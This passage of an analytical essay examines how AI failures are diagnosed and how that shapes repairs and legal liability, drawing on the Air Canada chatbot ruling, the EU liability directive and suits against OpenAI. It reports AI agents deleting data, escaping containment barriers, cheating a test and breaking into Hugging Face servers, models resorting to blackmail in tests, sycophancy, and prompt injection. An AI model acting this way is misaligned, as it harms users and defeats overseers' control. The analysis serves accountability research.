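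Approval by a person is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways an agent can go wrong, such as exceeding its authority or misreporting what it did. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they thought were hardest to notice. The study did not test what users would catch, but their ratings suggest that approval may work worst where a mistake would do the most harm. Hoffmann gives an example from driving, where US investigators found many crashes in which a car's automated driving system returned control to the driver less than a second before impact.

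Limits have little effect on harm that consists of words. No restriction on database access would have stopped GPT-4o from encouraging someone's impulsive plan.

How well a barrier holds up as models improve depends on the cause of the failure. Suppose agents at one company make 1,000 attempts a year to delete live data, and a barrier stops 99% of them, so 10 succeed. A more skilful model might get past the barrier 10% of the time. If the attempts came from confusion, greater skill should also make them rarer, and if they fell to 100, there would still be 10 deletions. If they came from a learned habit of finishing tasks at any cost, there might still be 1,000 attempts, and deletions would rise to 100. The company's records from before the upgrade would look identical in both cases. OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that repaired barriers can fail quickly, when they found a new way onto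 the internet within two days of restarting behind them.

### How often a wrong label has led to a wrong repair

There is little direct evidence that the diagnosis changes which repair works. No published case appears to show a developer mistaking one of the three causes for another, making the repair for the wrong cause, and then discovering that the failure continued. Most of the table at the start of this section is inferred from how the repairs work.

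The GPT-4o launch comes closest to showing that how a company categorises failures can affect a real decision. The tests OpenAI used to block releases mostly covered malicious users, and its testers' unease seemed to be about style, so neither stopped the launch. However, this was a failure to prevent the problem. Once OpenAI recognised the flattery, it found a plausible cause and chose repairs to match. Even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch, given how much weight the company put on users' approval.

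Anthropic's experience is evidence of what can happen when a developer chooses a repair before understanding the cause. Kutasov and colleagues say the cause of the failures was unclear at first. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Anthropic also changed other things between those models, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence that the narrow repair was at fault. But even those experiments show only the effect of treating a symptom, not the effect of misclassifying a failure.

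Hospitals have studied the link between diagnosis and repair for longer. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* examined 300 investigations and placed almost half of the contributing factors at the level of individual people. A review of other research, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, found that fewer than 7% of recommendations were strong ones aimed at the wider system, such as standardising equipment. The review suggests that investigators who look for individual mistakes tend to recommend changes to individual behaviour. It also mentions poor training and lack of expertise as possible reasons for weak recommendations, and some investigators may prefer recommendations that are easy to carry out.

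The hospital studies make it plausible that people would be less likely to change the training signal if an AI database or reporting form had no category for a wrong objective. They don't establish this, because they compare individual causes with system causes, not ignorance with attacks or wrong objectives. Companies could provide better evidence in their own postmortems. NDTV quotes Masad's promise of a postmortem to "determine exactly what happened" to Lemkin's database. It would be most useful if it recorded the cause the company first suspected, the repair it chose and whether the same behaviour later appeared somewhere the repair didn't cover.

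## How the diagnosis changes who is held responsible

An AI model has no money and can't be sued, so responsibility falls on the provider that built it, the deployer that put it to use, an attacker or the user. A court can order a shop to honour its chatbot's promise, for example. Courts usually begin by asking whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and took reasonable care or, if a product caused the harm, whether it was defective. They then consider whether somebody misused the product in a way its maker should have foreseen, and whether an outsider's act broke the chain of causation between the defendant's fault and the harm. They don't ask whether the failure was a capability, adversarial or value failure.

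### Reasonable care and the Air Canada case

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told Moffatt to apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if the trip was over. But the airline didn't offer these fares to people who applied after travelling. Moffatt flew at full price, applied by the chatbot's deadline and got no refund.

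In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this reliance led to a loss. The duty followed from the relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Air Canada also noted that the correct rule was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

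Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal decided the case without knowing whether a language model had made up the answer, which would be a capability failure, or staff had written an outdated script, which would be an operator failure. Air Canada owed Moffatt the money either way. The cause would have mattered if Air Canada had tried to recover the money from a software supplier, because a supplier might be held responsible for a faulty model but not for a script the airline wrote.

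In other negligence cases, the cause matters from the start. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, the right-hand side should include only that part.

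Suppose a shop's chatbot makes false promises that cost customers $10,000 a year, and keeping its copy of the refund policy up to date would cost $2,000. If the chatbot makes the promises because it lacks the current policy, the update might prevent 90% of the loss, or $9,000, and skipping it would be careless. The update might prevent only 5%, or $500, if the chatbot makes them because it has learned to please customers. Skipping it would then be reasonable, though the shop might still have been careless in training the chatbot on satisfaction ratings. Which precaution the shop should have taken therefore depends on the diagnosis, although a court would judge the shop by what it could have known beforehand.

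### Three kinds of defect

Product liability generally makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even if the victim can't prove carelessness. American courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect is a risk in the whole product line that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger they could have avoided.

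A misspecified objective resembles a design defect. The hospital system that learned to rank emergency patients by treatment cost, for example, works as its provider built it. Every copy has the same fault, which comes from a decision about what to reward. The provider could also have trained the system on medical need instead.

Goal misgeneralisation resembles a design defect less closely than a misspecified objective does, because the training signal may have been right and the training situations too narrow. A victim would have to show that a reasonable developer would have included other situations. Even with a misspecified objective, the developer chooses only the reward and finds out later what the model has learned from it, whereas an engineer who puts a fuel tank in a dangerous place can see where it is on the drawing.

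A capability failure may not be a defect, since a product doesn't have to be perfect. A translation app that misreads a rare idiom is probably not defective, but a medical translator that confuses "once a day" with "eleven a day" probably is. The answer depends largely on what use the provider sold the system for and what it said about the system's limits. Manufacturing defects should be uncommon, because copies of a model are normally identical. Poisoned training data comes close to a manufacturing defect, since the resulting model differs from what its developer intended, but every copy differs in the same way.

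The table applies these distinctions to a patient who dies after the hospital's system gives him a low priority. The entries are an interpretation, and a real case could fit several rows.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Question likely to decide the case | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system did not recognise his symptoms | Capability | Was it safe enough for emergency patients, and did the provider explain its limits? | Provider |
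| An intruder altered the records it read | Adversarial | Should the provider or the hospital have prevented such an attack? | Intruder, and anyone whose poor security helped |
| It ranked patients by the cost of treatment | Value | Would a reasonable alternative objective have been safer? | Provider |
| Staff ignored a warning not to use it for heart patients | Operator | Did the hospital take reasonable care? | Hospital |

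### Foreseeable misuse and outside acts

A manufacturer has to allow for some misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even if the label says it is only for sitting. Misuse usually helps a manufacturer's defence more if it was hard to foresee.

Courts may find that a stranger's crime broke the chain of causation if it was extraordinary, but often not if it was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. An assistant that reads email from strangers will receive hostile email, so its provider would have trouble blaming the sender of an ordinary prompt injection. The provider would have a better argument if the attacker had spent months combining several unknown flaws. Finding that a failure was adversarial therefore doesn't clear the provider, but it makes the main issue whether the provider's security was adequate.

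In one pending dispute, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the constitutional protection of speech doesn't shield the company. If her allegation is true, the gunman misused the model, which may have done just what he wanted.

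### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies bring to market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its only test for a defect is whether the product offers the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it as an online service, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Three parts of the directive are especially relevant to the cause of a failure.

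A court has to consider how a product's ability to go on learning after release affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. A provider whose chatbot went on learning from customers' ratings could not escape liability by arguing that the chatbot developed the harmful behaviour on its own. Most value failures in language models arise in training before release, so they would fall under the general test of expected safety instead.

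A product can be defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability, and a manufacturer that still controls the software can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. These rules cover some adversarial failures, but the victim still has to establish a defect. No known method fully prevents prompt injection, so a court will have to decide how much protection the public may expect. The public could reasonably expect limits on what a model can do after reading a stranger's text, even if nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in that text.

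The third part concerns harm that a defect and a third party cause together. The third party's act doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If an attacker exploits a defective system and causes €100,000 of damage, the manufacturer owes the victim the full amount even if a court considers the attacker 70% to blame. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of this from the attacker. A court may reduce the payment if the victim was also at fault. For example, it could fall to €80,000 if the victim was 20% to blame for not installing an update.

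Victims will rarely know why an AI system failed, but under the directive they can sometimes win without finding out. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The family of the heart patient might therefore win without proving whether the system misread his symptoms or ranked him by cost. The provider can rebut these presumptions, which gives it a reason to investigate the cause.

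Disclosure covers only evidence the defendant has, so a provider that kept no logs has none to disclose. The preamble partly closes this gap by extending the presumption to products that lack the logging required by law.

The provider also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the provider knew. Researchers have written about misspecified objectives for years, so a provider that trained a system to predict costs would struggle to use this defence. It is more likely to work for a misgeneralised goal that appears only in a rare situation.

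A deployer is not automatically liable under the directive, but the hospital would count as a manufacturer if it presented the system as its own, or substantially modified it and then put it into service. Otherwise, a claim against the hospital for poor supervision would depend on national negligence law. If a software company had built the hospital's system on another firm's general-purpose model, that other firm could be liable for a defect in the model. But it would have a defence if the fault came from the software company's design of its product, such as retraining the model to predict costs.

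The directive covers only some kinds of harm, and many of the best-known AI incidents would fall outside it even if they happened in the EU after the new rules applied. The next table is an interpretation.

| Event | Could the victim claim under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's system gives a patient too low a priority and he dies | Yes | It covers death and injury |
| An agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes | It covers the destruction of private data |
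| A chatbot wrongly promises a refund | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A prompt injection makes an assistant leak private files | No | A leak doesn't destroy data, and other laws cover privacy |
| An agent deletes a company's live database | No | It excludes data used for professional purposes |
| Agents break into another company's servers | No | Only natural persons can claim for their own losses |

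After a "yes", the claimant must still prove a defect or rely on a presumption of one. Claims under contract, negligence or data protection law may still be possible after a "no".

### Where American law differs

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and whether a chatbot is a product is still disputed. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If courts agree, people who say it harmed them will generally have to prove carelessness or rely on another kind of law. The EU's product liability directive treats software as a product but excludes "information", so a defendant there may argue that a chatbot's harmful words are information.

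US and EU law also differ in how they treat outside attackers. Many US states let a jury assign part of the blame to an attacker and reduce what the company pays, at least for some losses. A company that was 30% responsible for $100,000 of damage might then owe only $30,000, and the victim would bear the rest if nobody caught the attacker or the attacker had no money. Showing that an attack contributed to a failure can therefore reduce what a defendant owes much more in those states than in the EU.

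California has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a victim may need little technical diagnosis to show this. Under the risk-benefit test, a product is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Once the victim has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the risks don't outweigh the benefits. This test leads to a comparison with other possible designs, so what the model was rewarded for in training could become important evidence.

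### Misuse or design in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes strict liability and negligence claims, each for both defective design and failure to warn. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the family's description of what happened as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, notes that the family relies on how safe an ordinary customer would expect the product to be.

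In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. In the filing, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to PC Gamer, which relayed a Guardian report.

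If the family is right about the design, this was a value failure, in which the chatbot competently kept a user engaged when it should have protected him. In its answer, OpenAI says the cause lay with the user and his circumstances. A third possibility is that the model was trying to apply its safeguards and lost track, which would be a capability failure. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The chat logs could help separate these explanations, especially if investigators replayed the conversations at different lengths and with different versions of the model.

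The claim that the use was unforeseeable looks weak. OpenAI's policies prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, so the company had probably anticipated it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of Raine's mentions of suicide. OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger, because the family has to link the chatbot's behavior to the death of someone who was already at risk. But California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the family doesn't have to prove it was the only cause.

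No court has decided who is right. In February 2026, the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put *Raine* under joint management with other suits against OpenAI. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted twelve at the time, and The San Francisco Focal counted 33 on 1 December. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit, about a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge ruled on whether that suit could proceed alongside the state cases and didn't decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

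### Adversarial prompting and the Grok images

In January 2026, a dispute over Grok was about whether its users had attacked it or simply used it. People had been asking xAI's chatbot to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them sexual. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, attributed some unexpected images to adversarial prompting and described them as bugs the company would fix. Regulators, including Britain's Ofcom and California's attorney general, opened investigations into the product and the company's safeguards.

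Musk's explanation could be true of some images and not others. If a user needed a long, carefully worded prompt to get past a refusal, it is fair to call the failure adversarial. If the user typed a short, plain request and Grok complied, there was no safeguard to defeat, and the product allowed the misuse. Investigators could send Grok a sample of ordinary requests and count how many it fulfilled. If it fulfilled 80 of 100 plain requests for sexualised pictures of strangers, blocking clever prompts would have solved very little of the problem.

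The company may be responsible under either description. Sexualised images of real people are among the most familiar abuses of image generators, so the company could easily have foreseen this misuse. A tool that refuses to undress people in uploaded photographs is also an obvious alternative design. The user who asks for such an image can also be responsible, and in many places may have committed a crime, but the user's responsibility doesn't determine whether the product was acceptable.

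### The state attorneys general's lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly allege a kind of false advertising, in which OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on policy.

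A deception claim depends less on diagnosis than a defect claim does, because the state compares what the company told the public with how the product behaved. The complaints list dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, help with violence or suicide, and poor tax advice. Bad tax advice is most likely a capability failure, while encouraging delusions may come from a learned habit of agreeing with users. Either could contradict a company's promise that its product was "trustworthy and reliable".

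The cause of the failure matters again when the states try to show what OpenAI knew or intended. They cite some models' flattery as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. That evidence is weaker if the flattery came from a misspecified objective, because a company can reward the wrong thing without wanting the result, as OpenAI says it did with the GPT-4o update. To prove that OpenAI intended to manipulate users, the states would need evidence about what managers were told and why they chose the reward.

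The complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa's includes a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so Bernard and Hendrix expected nine state courts to consider many of the same claims in parallel. The suits are at an early stage, and their claims remain allegations.

### Whether "rogue" and "misaligned" excuse anyone

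People also disagree about how to describe the agents in the Hugging Face break-in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling agents "misaligned" or "rogue" shifts attention from managers to machines. In their view, a model has no independent intent, and its outputs result from human processes and decisions. They warn that investigators who start with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it".

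Nguyen and colleagues cite as evidence a list of decisions made over 64 days. OpenAI let the evaluation continue after the early warnings in May and June, and resumed it in July after a partial repair. It confirmed on 20 July that its models were involved in the break-in, but did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and it found one last copy still running on 29 July. Because people made all of these decisions, Nguyen and colleagues prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which companies can be held accountable.

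"Rogue" is a misleading word for the agents at Hugging Face, which were trying to pass the test that OpenAI had given them. The word suggests an employee who has slipped out of an employer's control, and courts sometimes excuse employers when a worker goes on a "frolic" unconnected with the job. Of these disputes, Air Canada's came closest to a rogue-agent defence. The airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the argument failed.

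When people use "misaligned" carefully, they mean a technical diagnosis of value failure. That diagnosis involves no claim about free will and doesn't excuse anyone. If an engineer finds that a bridge collapsed because a bolt had corroded, the inspector who ignored the rust is just as responsible as before.

In the Hugging Face case, the technical finding implicates OpenAI, because its staff had designed the training rewards that favoured cheating. An inquiry that looked only at isolation and monitoring would overlook this and probably recommend stronger barriers, although agents had already got around repaired ones. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable. That is fair in the sense that OpenAI could have switched them off, but it doesn't explain why the agents kept attacking the barriers.

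A finding of misalignment can also weaken a provider's legal position. Once the provider knows that its models cheat when they can't complete a task, it can foresee that they will do so again, and a court can expect it to have taken more precautions if they do.

A company may prefer not to look for a cause that could count against it. The law already protects repairs to some extent. Under the EU directive, releasing a better version of a product doesn't by itself show that the old one was defective, and American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of fault. An internal report on why the model failed often has no such protection. Rules that require companies to investigate would help, because a company that avoided a bad finding by not investigating would be in breach.

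Investigators still have a practical reason to look at management early, as Nguyen and colleagues advise. Outsiders may be unable to test a company's model, but emails and meeting notes are easier to demand and understand. Investigators can find out who knew about the message board in May without first settling what the agents were trying to achieve.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little power to prevent the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human closest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

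The 2018 Uber crash fits this description fairly well. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking system, but prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone before the crash. But she was the only person prosecutors charged, and she had the least influence over the car's design.

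Operator failure is therefore a risky diagnosis if the investigator considers only the nearest operator. To decide whether a nurse should have overruled the hospital's ranking, an investigator needs to know what she could see, how long she had and whether she had the authority to change it. The investigator could also give ten other trained nurses the same screen and workload. If nine of them accept the ranking too, the fault is mainly in how the hospital or the provider set up the work. By contrast, a lawyer who submits invented cases to a court usually had time to look them up.

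The EU directive offers some protection against this kind of scapegoating. If the system was defective and the nurse failed to notice, her mistake counts as the act of a third party, so it doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient's family. She could still face a disciplinary hearing or a negligence claim under national law.

### Whom the reports blame

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) recorded causes and responsible parties separately for 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, drawn from the AIAAIC collection. Two researchers coded the incidents and resolved their disagreements through discussion. An incident could have several causes, so the cause counts add up to 229.

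| Cause | Incidents | Share of the 202 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | 58% | Using people's data without telling them |
| Human | 69 | 34% | Making a deepfake to harass someone |
| AI technical | 25 | 12% | A chatbot's false accusation |
| Developer | 10 | 5% | Building a tool to undress people in photographs |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% | A gap in the law |

The companies that develop AI and their partners were the largest group of responsible parties, even though the "developer" cause is rare in this table. Both results can be true because that cause covers only the decision to build a harmful function into a system. When a developer trained a model on customers' data without consent, the researchers recorded an organisational cause but still held the developer responsible.

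These proportions broadly support Nguyen and colleagues, since organisational decisions were involved far more often than technical errors. But the study covered incidents about privacy and ethics, where missing consent is a common complaint, so the same proportions may not hold for agents that delete databases. It also relied on public reports, and its selection missed many cases. When the researchers checked 20 reports without a privacy or ethics label, 12 met their definitions. If that rate held for all 412 unlabelled reports, about 247 more incidents would have qualified, which is more than the study included.

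The study's technical causes cover errors and bias, with no separate code for a wrong objective. The study also lists AI algorithms among the "responsible entities", next to companies, governments and malicious users. That may be shorthand for a technical cause, but it treats software as responsible, an idea the tribunal rejected in Air Canada's case. A database could avoid the problem by recording who could have prevented the failure, because that would have to be a person or an organisation.
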